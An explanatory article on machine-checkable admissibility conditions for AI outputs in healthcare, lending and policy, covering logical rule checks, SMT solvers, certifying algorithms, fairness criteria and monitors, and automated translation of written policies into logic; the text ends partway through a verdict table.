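# Machine-checkable admissibility conditions for AI outputs in high-stakes decisions

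## What is an admissibility condition, and what does it mean for a machine to check it?

An admissibility condition is a stated test that an AI system's output must pass before anyone may act on it. The output may be a draft prescription, a credit decision, a reading of an insurance policy or a ruling on a benefit claim. The condition is machine-checkable if a program can determine whether the output passes without needing a person to interpret the words. Pharmacies and banks ran simple tests like this on human entries long before language models existed, such as flagging a dose above a ceiling or stopping a payment above a limit. Language models have widened the range of outputs that need testing, because they produce fluent text on almost any case, and the fluency is no guide to whether the text is right.

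Most of the interest centres on healthcare, finance, insurance and public policy. Errors in these fields harm particular people, such as patients on the wrong dose or applicants who lose a loan. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) calls a domain high-stakes if outputs there can affect health, liberty, legal status, public deliberation or comparable basic interests, and all four fields plausibly qualify.

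People in these fields also have a claim to reasons. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that the right that matters to the subject of an automated decision is a right to a justification, which differs from an account of the machine's inner workings. They compare this to an appeal court, which accepts the facts as the trial court found them and reviews whether the stated reasons hold up, without trying to discover what really moved the judge. A check on an output is fairly similar, since it concerns the decision and the rule. However, it does not supply the whole justification, and Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone can automate the moral reasoning involved.

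It also helps that institutions in these fields have already written down many of their rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes an Amazon service that checks chatbot answers against company policies. The paper points out that policy documents rely on rule-like statements that suit formal logic, such as "if the airline cancels the flight, the passenger gets a refund."

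### A prescription renewal in English and in logic

Suppose a patient asks a clinic to renew a prescription and an AI system drafts the renewal. Utah has a pilot in which an AI system handles real renewals. The clinic in this example is imaginary and has three rules.

| Rule in English | The same rule in logic |
|---|---|
| The drug is on the clinic's approved list. | drug(y) ∈ List(r) |
| The drug and the dose match the current prescription. | drug(y) = drug(x) ∧ dose(y) = dose(x) |
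| If the drug calls for a yearly kidney test, the patient had one in the past 365 days. | needsTest(drug(y), r) → daysSinceTest(x) ≤ 365 |

Here x is the case (the recorded facts about the patient and the current prescription), r is the rules, including the approved list, and y is the output, the draft renewal. The sign ∈ means "is a member of", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The admissibility condition A(x, r, y) is the statement that all three rules hold. It is a predicate, which means that it is either true or false for any given case, rules and output.

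The checker is the program that tries to determine whether an output meets the condition. It returns pass, reject or undecided. It needs "undecided" because a record can have gaps. If a drug calls for a kidney test and the record has no test date, neither pass nor reject would be justified. Jülich proposes three similar statuses for machine claims in public matters and argues that abstention should be mandatory when the evidence justifies neither side.

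Even in this small example, formalising the rule, or translating it into logic, settles questions that the English left open. The English rule doesn't specify whether one 10 mg tablet a day is the same dose as 5 mg twice a day, but the code that computes dose(x) must treat them as either the same or different. The checker takes the recorded facts as true, so it does not detect wrong entries in the record.

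### Solvers and entailment

A few lines of ordinary code can check the three rules above. When many rules interact, or when facts are missing, a checker usually uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. The common type is the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, Barrett and Tinelli define SMT as the problem of determining whether a logical formula is satisfiable with respect to some theory, such as integer arithmetic.

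A solver tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, but a checker must establish whether the rules and recorded facts entail a conclusion. They entail it when there is no counterexample, meaning no case in which the rules and facts hold but the conclusion is false. The checker therefore gives the solver the rules, the facts and the negation of the conclusion. If these cannot all hold together, the conclusion is entailed and the output passes.

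In the earlier example of the missing test date, the result depends on whether the drug requires the test. If it does, the solver finds one possible case in which the last test was 400 days ago and another in which it was 100 days ago, so the checker returns undecided. If the drug needs no test, no value of the missing date can break the rule, so the checker can pass the renewal.

An and colleagues give an example that is harder to work out in one's head. A senior with $35.40 wants to enter a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers that the money is not enough. Regular admission is $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that, or $37.50. A 40% senior discount lowers the price to $22.50, a processing fee adds $10, and a 10% tax brings the total to $35.75, which is over the budget. But the policy also lets visitors pay up to half of the admission fee in credits, which cost 60 cents per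 dollar of value, though using them caps the discount at 25%. With that smaller discount, the fee including processing is $38.125. The visitor can buy $15 worth of credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of about $35.34 with tax, which is within the budget. The chatbot's answer is consistent with the rules but does not follow from them, so the service does not label it valid. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the answer, with plausible reasoning.

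Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle every question of logical consequence. On some kinds of constraint, a solver will run out of time or stop without an answer, and a checker has to treat that outcome as undecided too.

### An admissible output, a correct output, a good decision, an approved system

Suppose the patient stopped taking the drug in March and nobody updated the record. The draft renewal satisfies all three rules, so it is admissible, but it is incorrect because it presents an abandoned prescription as current. Now suppose the record is accurate and the patient has started to have dizzy spells. The draft is admissible and correct as a renewal, but the good decision would be to call the patient in. The checker may also reject a renewal that a doctor might rightly sign, if the drug is missing from the approved list only because the clinic has not reviewed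 it yet.

Better logic does not close these gaps. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that a conclusion can follow from true premises and still lead people to infer something the premises do not support. For example, "every patient tolerated the drug" implies "some patients tolerated the drug", but a reader who sees only the second statement will conclude that others did not.

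Approving a system is also different from checking an output's admissibility, because approval comes before any particular output exists. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence about what a model can do from the authority to deploy it in a given setting. It proposes basing that authority on six properties of the deployment, including monitoring, a named responsible party and a route of appeal. A renewal can be admissible or inadmissible whether or not the system that produced it was approved.

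Approval can be machine-readable too. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes to score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability, and to approve it if the lowest score reaches a threshold set for the jurisdiction and the use. An approved deployment gets a digitally signed certificate, which the authority can later revoke. This is a single author's proposal, and its definition of the risk score conflicts with its formula. The score is defined as the expected probability and severity of harm, but the formula requires a high score for approval, so taken literally it rejects low-risk systems. Presumably a high score is meant to indicate low risk, but a machine would apply the formula as written. The certificate covers the deployment and is issued without checking any individual prescription.

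### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for acceptability if every acceptable output meets it, and sufficient if every output that meets it is acceptable. The renewal rules are necessary, at least for a clinic that treats its approved list as binding. They are not sufficient, because they don't cover allergies, pregnancy, drug interactions, or the dizzy spells.

Adding rules for each of these would improve the condition but not make it sufficient, because the list of things that can make a renewal unwise has no obvious end, and many of the relevant facts are not in the record. Most real checks have the same limitation. They specify what must not be wrong with an output, because written rules tend to take that form. Konrad and colleagues say much the same of their deployment requirements, which permit an institution that meets them to consider deployment but do not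 compel it to go ahead.

A necessary condition, applied correctly, never stops an acceptable output, but it may let unacceptable ones through. A sufficient condition, applied correctly, lets through only acceptable outputs, but it may stop many acceptable ones too.

### Counting the errors

A false pass is an unacceptable output that the checker passes. A false rejection is an acceptable output that the checker does not pass, whether it returns reject or undecided. Coverage is the share of acceptable outputs that the checker passes. Much of the literature uses terms from statistics. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), for example, counts false positives to measure a verifier's soundness and false negatives to measure its completeness.

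The figures below are invented. Of 1,000 draft renewals, 800 are acceptable and 200 are not, and three checkers examine all of them.

| Checker | Acceptable outputs passed | False rejections | False passes | Coverage | False passes as a share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes nothing | 0 | 800 | 0 | 0% | no passes |
| Strict | 40 | 760 | 2 | 5% | 4.8% |
| Lenient | 760 | 40 | 40 | 95% | 5.0% |

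The checker that passes nothing makes no false passes. The strict checker makes only two in 1,000 drafts, so its owner could truthfully advertise that 99.8% of its decisions are free of them, but staff would still have to read 958 of the drafts themselves. The strict checker makes fewer false passes than the lenient one mainly because it passes so few drafts. Its passes are not much more reliable, since about one in twenty is wrong in both cases.

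Something close to this happens in practice. An and colleagues tested their service on 1,131 valid statements and 558 that were not valid. In its strictest setting, it passed 169 of the valid statements and 10 of the others. They define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that were false passes, which gives 99.4%. Coverage, the share of valid statements that passed, was only 14.9%, and 10 of the 179 passes, or 5.6%, were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge with extended reasoning, passed 55% of the valid statements, and 7.3% of its passes were wrong. The service's passes were therefore more reliable, but by less than the 99.4% suggests. Readers can learn very little from a soundness figure without the coverage, although low coverage may matter less when the checker explains what is missing and the model can try again, as the service is designed to allow.

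### Why checking can be easier than producing

In 1989 Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began building LEDA, a library of algorithms for graphs, which are networks of nodes connected by edges. Some early programs were wrong. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow recount in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) that the program for testing whether a graph is planar declared some planar graphs non-planar. A graph is planar if it can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Around 1995 the project turned to certifying algorithms. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues define these as algorithms that return each output with a certificate, an easily verified proof that this particular output is right. A simple checker then tests the certificate.

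*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the idea with the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose a program outputs 12 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60, with the numbers −2 and 3 as its certificate. The checker confirms that 12 divides both 84 and 60, and that −2 × 84 + 3 × 60 = 12. These checks are enough because any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide −2 × 84 + 3 × 60, which is 12, so no common divisor can be larger than 12. The user does not need to know how the program found its answer, or whether it would get the next pair right.

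The saving in effort can be large. One LEDA program finds the largest possible set of edges in a graph such that no two share a node, which computer scientists call a maximum matching. The description of the algorithm and its implementation takes up 15 pages, and the checker fits on one. Abdulaziz and colleagues report that the team proved several checkers correct and put the effort of doing the same for the 330-line matching program at several man-years. (A decade later they had largely finished a proof of the underlying algorithm.)

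The gap is wider still for an AI model, because verifying the model would mean showing that it never produces an unacceptable output on any input. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that, for programs in general, no body of finitely checkable evidence can clear every program that never does a forbidden thing. Checking one finished output avoids that problem because the record to check is finite. This is also why, as Konrad and colleagues observe, a system can be opaque inside and still checkable from outside for a narrow use.

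A simple checker can also be wrong. The attempt to verify the matching checker showed that it never tested whether the edges in the answer belonged to the graph, which its programmers had taken for granted. The three renewal rules above have a similar gap, since none of them requires the draft to name the patient who made the request.

A certificate for the renewal would point to the entry on the approved list, the current prescription and the latest kidney test. A checker could follow these pointers in an instant, and it would not matter that a language model had assembled them. McConnell and colleagues acknowledge that for many problems nobody yet knows a certifying algorithm, but the difficulty with the renewal is more basic. A short proof shows that any answer that passes the check for the greatest common divisor is correct, but there is no proof that a patient who meets the three rules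 should go on taking this drug.

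## Which kinds of property can be written as a check?

A checker can test the three renewal rules using only the draft, the patient's record and the approved list. People also expect decisions to have properties that cannot be tested from these alone, such as equal treatment, a low error rate or a good result. The table sorts eight kinds of property by what a checker must see to test them. As before, x is the case, r is the rules and y is the output. M(x) is the model's response to case x, and x′ is a second case.

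| Property | Formula | Example | What the checker needs | Is one output enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | lossCode(y) ∈ Permitted | An insurance claim carries a valid loss code | The output and a list of codes | Yes |
| Arithmetic and limits | dailyDose(y) ≤ maxDose(weight(x)) | A child's dose is under the ceiling for her weight | The output and a few recorded facts | Yes |
| Explicit rules | decision(y) = grant ↔ eligible(x, r) | A benefit office grants a pension exactly when the rules allow it | The output, the facts and the formalised rules | Yes |
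| Support in a record | every claim in y follows from the cited record | A discharge summary lists only diagnoses found in the chart | The output and the record | Yes |
| Relational | D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′) | Two drivers with similar histories get similar premiums | Two or more cases and a measure of similarity | No |
| Population | missed emergencies ÷ all emergencies ≤ 1% | A triage tool rarely sends an emergency home | Many outputs and the right answers | No |
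| Outcome | possible to write, but its value is unknown in advance | The new drug lowers the patient's blood pressure | Facts from after the decision | No |
| Evaluative | none that people agree on | A cut in someone's benefit is proportionate | Someone's judgement | For a person, perhaps |

A hypothetical loan application can illustrate all eight kinds of property. A woman who earns $4,000 a month asks a lender for $12,000 over three years, at 9% interest, to pay off a credit card. She pays $1,300 a month on her debts, including $500 on the card, and has $2,100 in savings. An AI system drafts a refusal, citing her debt-to-income ratio (her monthly debt payments as a share of her monthly income).

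### Four checks on the refusal alone

A check on form confirms that the draft contains one of the permitted decisions and that a refusal comes with a reason code from the lender's list. This catches malformed output, but it would pass a refusal of any applicant for any listed reason.

The arithmetic check recomputes the numbers. The monthly payment on the new loan is 12,000 × 0.0075 ÷ (1 − 1.0075⁻³⁶), or $381.60. Adding this to the $1,300 and dividing by $4,000 gives a ratio of 42.0%. The draft passes if it gives the same figure. The only remaining choice is how to round, which matters when an applicant is very close to a limit.

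Suppose the lender's policy is to refuse an applicant whose ratio, counting the new loan, is above 40%, unless her savings would cover six payments on it, and to approve everyone else. In logic, with ↔ for "exactly when":

decision(y) = refuse ↔ ratio(x) > 0.40 ∧ savings(x) < 6 × payment(x)

Six payments come to $2,289.60, and she has $2,100. The rules entail a refusal, so the draft passes again. The formula needs "exactly when" because one that only required refusal above the limit would also let the system refuse people below it.

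Support in the record is harder to check. The draft cites a payslip for the income and a credit report for the debts. If both are structured data, the checker looks up two numbers. But if the draft also claims that the applicant's hours are unstable and cites a letter from her employer, the checker must decide whether the letter supports the claim. A letter that mentions busier summers might or might not. To test this with a solver, someone or something must first translate the claim and the letter into logic. Alternatively, a person or another model can read them.

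Suppose the refusal passes here too. It is well formed, the sums are right, the policy requires it and the documents back it up.

### Like treatment of like cases

Last week the same lender approved a man with similar finances. The woman's file has no record of this, so no check on her file alone could detect it.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) turns the idea of treating similar people similarly into the inequality in the table, D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′). Computer scientists call this condition individual fairness. The term d(x, x′) measures, from 0 to 1, how different two people are for the purpose at hand. M(x) is the set of probabilities the system gives to the possible outcomes for person x, and D is the distance between two such sets. If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, D is the difference between the two people's chances of approval. For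 example, if two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 30% chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 20% and 40%.

The lender's own policy can fail this condition. If the man's ratio was 39.8%, the policy approves him with certainty and refuses her with certainty, so D is 1, and the condition holds only if the lender rates the two as different as any two applicants can be. Any fixed cut-off has the same problem, however close the applicants on either side of it are. To satisfy the condition near the cut-off, the lender would have to decide borderline cases partly at random. A lender that refused everybody would satisfy it, because identical treatment makes D zero for every pair.

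Someone must also choose d, which means deciding, for example, whether a ratio two points lower is worth the same as 20 points of credit score. Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator would usually impose the measure, or a civil rights organisation would propose one, and they count justifying it among the most challenging parts of their framework. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with two job applicants who each have a year of experience, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. It is not obvious how far apart they are, or which of them is closer to a third candidate.

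*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests a less demanding approach, in which a panel of experts scores a small sample of pairs, but concedes that a sample cannot guarantee the condition for every pair. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, require only that the condition hold for a random pair of people, with a small probability of error. That makes it easier to learn a fair rule from data, but it limits only the rate of violations across many pairs, so the woman and the man could be one of the permitted exceptions.

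A checker can avoid most of the argument about similarity by testing only differences that clearly shouldn't matter. It takes the woman's application, changes the name to a man's, runs the model again and compares the two answers. If they differ, it has found a violation. The checker doesn't need a second applicant, but it needs access to the model, because the refusal letter can't show what the model would have written to someone else. Language models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so the checker should also rerun the unaltered application a few times to see how much the answer varies by chance.

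*Fairness Testing* (2017) presented Themis, an early tool that generates test inputs for software and measures discrimination by cause and effect. The usual measure, according to a survey also called *Fairness Testing* (2022), is the share of generated inputs for which changing a sensitive attribute changes the output. Random inputs may turn up few such cases, so later tools search for them. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same criterion to language models and treats each violation as a software bug.

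Two Bank of England economists, writing in a personal capacity, ran a test of this kind on mortgages. For *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) built 1,500 pairs of synthetic US applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan size and other credit details, but one carried a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. The main model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, could answer only with one letter for approval or another for denial. Approval rates and the model's confidence showed no bias between the two sets of names. This is a weaker result than identical treatment within every pair, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the averages.

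Changing one attribute can also mislead. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) point out that many other features correlate with race or gender, so a checker that changes an applicant's race but not their postcode may create a kind of person who hardly exists. They instead match each applicant with a real one from the other group who had the same recorded outcome and the closest financial features, and they can discard matches that are too distant. A feature counts as financial if it reflects the ability to repay, the law permits its use and it is not a strong proxy for a protected attribute. Measuring similarity this way still requires someone to choose which features count, and reasonable people could choose differently.

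Popoola and Sheppard also point out that comparing decisions cannot reveal when a model reaches the same decision about similar applicants for different reasons. For example, it might approve one mainly on credit score and income and the other mainly on employment history and collateral. To detect this, Popoola and Sheppard compare how much each feature contributed to the model's score, which requires access to the model's internal calculations.

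### Error rates and group fairness

The refusal may be one of thousands, and together they may show a pattern that no single letter shows. Suppose the system refuses the people it expects to default. For each group of applicants, four numbers describe how well it does:

- the base rate p, the share of applicants who would default
- the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of would-be defaulters whom the system refuses
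- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted
- the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of good payers whom the system refuses

It is tempting to require that the last three be equal across groups. But the four numbers are not independent. Out of all applicants, the share whom the system rightly refuses is p × TPR. For each right refusal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong refusals by the share of good payers, 1 − p, gives

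FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The base rate, the PPV and the TPR together determine the FPR. The next table shows this for two invented groups that both have a PPV and a TPR of 0.8, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would-be defaulters refused (TPR 0.8) | 400 | 160 |
| All refusals (PPV 0.8) | 500 | 200 |
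| Good payers refused | 100 | 40 |
| All good payers | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Both groups have the same PPV (the share of refused applicants who would default) and the same TPR (the share of defaulters who are refused). But the FPR (the share of good payers who are refused) is four times as high in group A as in group B. A lender with these applicants can meet a specification that requires all three rates to be equal across the groups only if its system never refuses a good payer.

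The identity comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) and arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, equal PPV and equal TPR would by themselves make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, so ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about their own criterion.

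Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three conditions on risk scores. The scores should be calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people with a risk score of 30% default. The average score of people who default should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who repay. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have the same default rate or the data allow perfect prediction. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it covers human loan officers as well as software.

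One reply is to choose a single criterion and accept differences in the others. The choice depends on which mistake matters most. A regulator worried about people who would repay a loan but are refused one might equalise false-positive rates. For a programme that offers help, such as extra tutoring, *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) suggests looking at who misses out on help they need. A checker can apply whichever criterion people choose, but the theorems give no reason to prefer one.

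Another reply is that exact equality is unnecessary. Bell and colleagues divided the range of possible error rates into a grid and counted the combinations that satisfy equal FPR, false-negative rate and PPV. As the tolerated gap grew from zero to ten percentage points, the count rose from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of five points, they found many workable combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved that anything close to satisfying their conditions must be close to one of the two special cases. A modest difference in base rates is close to the special case of equal base rates, but the 30-point difference in the invented example is too large. Even if PPV is 0.85 in group A and 0.80 in group B, and TPR is 0.775 and 0.825, the false-positive rates are still about 0.14 and 0.05.

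The same paper searched real data for workable decisions. In Taiwanese loan records, 20.9% of women and 24.2% of men defaulted, and the three criteria could be met approximately however many people the lender selected. In Ukrainian exam results, the base rates for one test were 4.3% for girls and 10.7% for boys, and no selection of any size met the criteria even approximately. So a gap in base rates below 20 points does not guarantee a solution, particularly when the outcome is rare. The search also used the true outcomes to pick its selections, which proves that a fair selection exists in the loan data, but a real model has to find it without knowing who will default.

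Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjust a model's outputs after training so that they violate three conflicting fairness criteria only slightly, and report little loss of performance. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes earlier work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar that enforces calibration on the scores and equal error rates on the yes-or-no decisions based on them, and establishes when suitable scores exist.

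Smola and Smola (2026) argue in *The Pokémon Theorem* that a lender could meet every criterion on its list without showing that it was fair. A typical criterion compares the average of some quantity, such as the approval rate, in two groups. Two groups whose data differ can match on any finite number of these averages, but the paper proves that some other criterion is always violated, although the worst possible violation shrinks as a well-chosen list gets longer. The theorem uses a demanding idea of fairness, under which any difference between the groups' data counts, and the violated criterion might be one that nobody has reason to care about. Still, it seems right that a list of group criteria specifies, at best, necessary conditions for fairness.

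### How many cases a statistical condition needs

Suppose an auditor examines n decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest error rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the q that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is about −q, so q is about 3/n. The auditor therefore needs about 300 decisions without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 1%, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it is at most 0.1%. If the sample contains one error, the auditor needs about 475 decisions instead of 300 to show that the rate is at most 1%.

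The bound assumes that the decisions are independent, that future cases will resemble the sampled ones and that the auditor recognises an error on sight. Checking conditions on groups takes much more data. To bound the false-positive rate for one group at 1%, the auditor needs 300 good payers from that group. If the group makes up a tenth of all applicants and 80% of its members would repay, the auditor needs about 3,750 applications. Comparing two groups takes even more data. If their error rates are around 5% and 7%, the auditor needs roughly 1,100 cases from each to measure the gap to within two percentage points.

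None of this shows whether the woman's refusal was correct, because the 1% limit applies to the stream of decisions as a whole. Her letter could be an error even if the stream easily meets the limit.

### Monitoring fairness while a system runs

A runtime monitor checks decisions as the system makes them and raises an alarm when a condition fails, whereas an audit before deployment uses data from past applicants. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes a monitor that tests whether the current run is fair without requiring any knowledge of how the system works.

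Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, have made such conditions short enough to write on one line. Their tool extends RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data, with operators for probabilities. If a stands for approval and g for membership of a group, a condition on approval rates is

`trigger abs(a.prob(given: g) - a.prob(given: ¬g)) > ε`

The alarm goes off when the approval rates differ by more than ε. The user can compute the rates over the whole history or a recent window, and can add a prior estimate so that a handful of early decisions doesn't set off the alarm. For the COMPAS data, the specification for true-positive rates shrank from 30 lines to 13. It takes more than one line because the monitor has to determine whether each defendant reoffended within two years.

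The team also connected the tool to an EU database in which large online platforms must report their moderation decisions. For the Google Play Store in December 2025, automated systems handled over 90% of the moderation of Italian and English content throughout the month. The figure for German often fell below 80%, except at weekends, when it approached 100%. Baumeister and colleagues suspect that some languages have too few fluent moderators. The monitor only detects the difference, so people would have to find out what caused it and whether it harmed anyone.

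Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, model decisions as tosses of coins whose biases may drift. They distinguish conditions on the share of approvals so far, which a monitor can count, from conditions on the underlying chance of approval, which it must estimate with a margin of error. They conclude that no single method suits every setting. If the lender updates its model in June, decisions from May are poor evidence about July, but a monitor that discards them has fewer cases and a wider margin of error. A monitor that runs a 95% test after every decision will also eventually raise false alarms, unless its designers correct for the repeated testing.

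Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a monitor that checks whether similar cases get similar results. It stores every past decision and searches the store whenever a new one arrives. If a similar earlier case had a clearly different result, it raises an alarm and lists the earlier cases for a person to examine. The search takes from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision on large models, which is fast enough to use. But a lender using it has to keep everyone's data, whereas a monitor for group fairness can keep a few running totals. Even if the monitor has raised no alarms, the model might still treat two similar people differently when such a pair applies.

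Some tools also change decisions to keep a group measure within bounds. For the lender, this could mean approving the next borderline applicant because of who was refused earlier in the week. Her result would then depend on her place in the queue, which is hard to reconcile with treating like cases alike.

### Outcomes and judgements

If the lender refuses the woman, nobody will ever know whether she would have repaid. Popoola and Sheppard mention this as a limitation of all credit data, because only approved applicants have a repayment history. It also undermines the false-positive rates above. An invented table can show how many good payers the system refused, but a real lender can't count them because they never got the chance to repay. The lender can monitor its approval rates and the defaults among people it approved. To learn about the applicants it would normally refuse, it would have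 to approve a random sample of them and bear the losses.

When a loan is approved, evidence of whether the decision was right does arrive, but it may take three years, so lenders usually rely on a prediction instead. A checker can instantly apply an arithmetic condition such as "the estimated chance of default is above 15%" to a single application, but it takes many past cases to establish whether such estimates are calibrated well enough to trust. The same is true when a clinic checks that a drug is the recommended one for a diagnosis, since the recommendation rests on what happened to earlier patients.

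Finally, suppose the lender's policy requires every refusal to be reasonable. The woman wanted the loan to pay off her credit card. Her debts currently take 32.5% of her income. The loan would replace her $500 monthly card payment with one of $381.60, lowering that share to 29.5%. The 42% calculated under the policy counts both payments. The refusal passed the checks on form, arithmetic, rules and records, but a loan officer who read the application would probably notice that it leaves her with higher monthly payments than the loan would have.

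The lender can fix this by adding a rule for loans that replace other debts. But as with the prescription renewal, the list of rules it might need has no obvious end, so no formula captures "reasonable". Chouldechova similarly calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A lender could define a proportionate refusal as one where the expected loss is at least twice the harm to the applicant. A program could easily check that once someone had given the harm a monetary value, but people who disagreed about whether the refusal was proportionate would probably disagree about that value.

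## How is a written policy turned into a check, and how often does the translation fail?

The lender's refusal rule fits on one line, and a person can put it into logic in a few minutes. An airline's refund policy is much longer and may state a general rule in one part and its exceptions in another. Specialists can translate such texts by hand, and for legislation they can use Catala, a language designed for the purpose, but the work is slow. Several groups therefore use language models to do the translation. This saves labour, but the checker then depends on the same kind of system that it checks.

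Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), the Amazon service from the park example, first translates the policy into a set of variables and logical rules, called a policy model. It needs to do this only once. Then, each time a chatbot answers a question, ARc translates the answer into the same variables, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

### From a document to a policy model

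ARc splits the document into short spans of text, because language models reason less reliably over long ones. A language model reads each span, picks out the statements that logic can express, and writes variables and rules for them in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. The park's low-season price becomes

`(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`

The operator comes first, so this reads "if it is the low season, the admission fee equals 0.75 times the base fee". If the code is malformed, the language model gets the error message and tries again.

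The service then combines the rules from all the spans. Rules from different spans may use different names for the same thing. Each variable comes with a short description in English. ARc converts each variable's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and merges variables whose embeddings are close. If two variables share a name but not a meaning, it renames them.

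The check goes wrong if the service merges two terms with different meanings or fails to merge two terms with the same meaning. Suppose a lender's policy refers to income before tax in one chapter and income after tax in another. If the service merges the two, it applies every rule about one to the other. If the policy instead uses two names for the same income and the service doesn't merge them, a rule that sets the figure under one name has no effect on a rule that uses it under the other.

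An and colleagues ran the process on a 274-page document and got 1,467 rules over 1,968 variables. The logic is fairly simple. It has numbers, true-or-false values and lists of named options, but it cannot express "for every" or "there is some", because the team judged that policies for human readers rarely need such complex statements. Tables of figures, cross-references and unstated assumptions are harder to translate, and the team advises human review for them.

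### Vetting the policy model

People can check the policy model for mistakes before it goes into use. A linter, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, lists unused variables, contradictory rules and groups of rules unconnected to the rest. Reviewers who know logic can read the rules in SMT-LIB. Others can read them in structured English, which fixed templates produce so that no language model can introduce errors when the rules are translated back. Both groups can also write test questions with known answers.

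When a test question fails, either the policy model or the translation of the question may be wrong. A solver can rule out translation errors by generating test cases directly from the policy model. It has proved what the model implies in each case, so if an expert disagrees with the result, the policy model must be wrong.

An and colleagues tried this on Ryanair's refund policy. The revision took several person-hours and turned up questions the policy left open. It was unclear what happens if someone dies on the day of travel rather than before it. It was also unclear whether passengers can claim the refund for delays of at least five hours if they took the delayed flight.

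Exceptions caused a different problem. Early on, the policy refuses refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. Later it lists circumstances in which they can get one after all. The service translated both parts as strict rules:

- didFlightOperate ∧ ¬didPassengerTravel → ¬isRefundEligible
- reason = deniedBoarding → isRefundEligible

If the airline turned a passenger away from a flight that then left, the first rule denies the refund and the second grants it. Both cannot hold, so no such passenger can exist in the policy model. A human reader assumes the exception overrides the general rule, but in this logic both rules apply unless someone writes the exception into the first one. ARc flagged a correct answer about such a passenger as impossible and displayed the two rules, so the reviewers could see what to fix.

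The team compared the two versions on 62 statements, of which 44 were valid. The unvetted model passed 11 of the valid statements and 2 of the 18 others. The vetted model passed 20 of the valid statements, still fewer than half, and none of the others. This is encouraging, but the test was small, and about two-thirds of the statements had been used in the vetting. With no false passes in 18 tries, the true rate could still be as high as about 15%, by the same reasoning as for the auditor's 300 decisions.

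### From an answer to a verdict

ARc translates each question and answer into a premise P and a conclusion C. In the park example, P is that the visitor is a senior, it is the low season and she has $35.40, and C is that she cannot enter.

Three language models make this translation independently, and a solver compares the results, because two formulas can look different but mean the same thing. The confidence in a pair (P, C) is the share of translations that imply "if P then C" without making P impossible. If two models produce "cannot enter" and the third produces "can enter", the first reading has a confidence of 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default, the service continues only if all three agree.

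The result is one of seven verdicts. In the table, M is the policy model, ⊨ means "entails" and ⊭ means "does not entail".

| Verdict | Condition | Pass, reject or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is over the length limit | Undecided |
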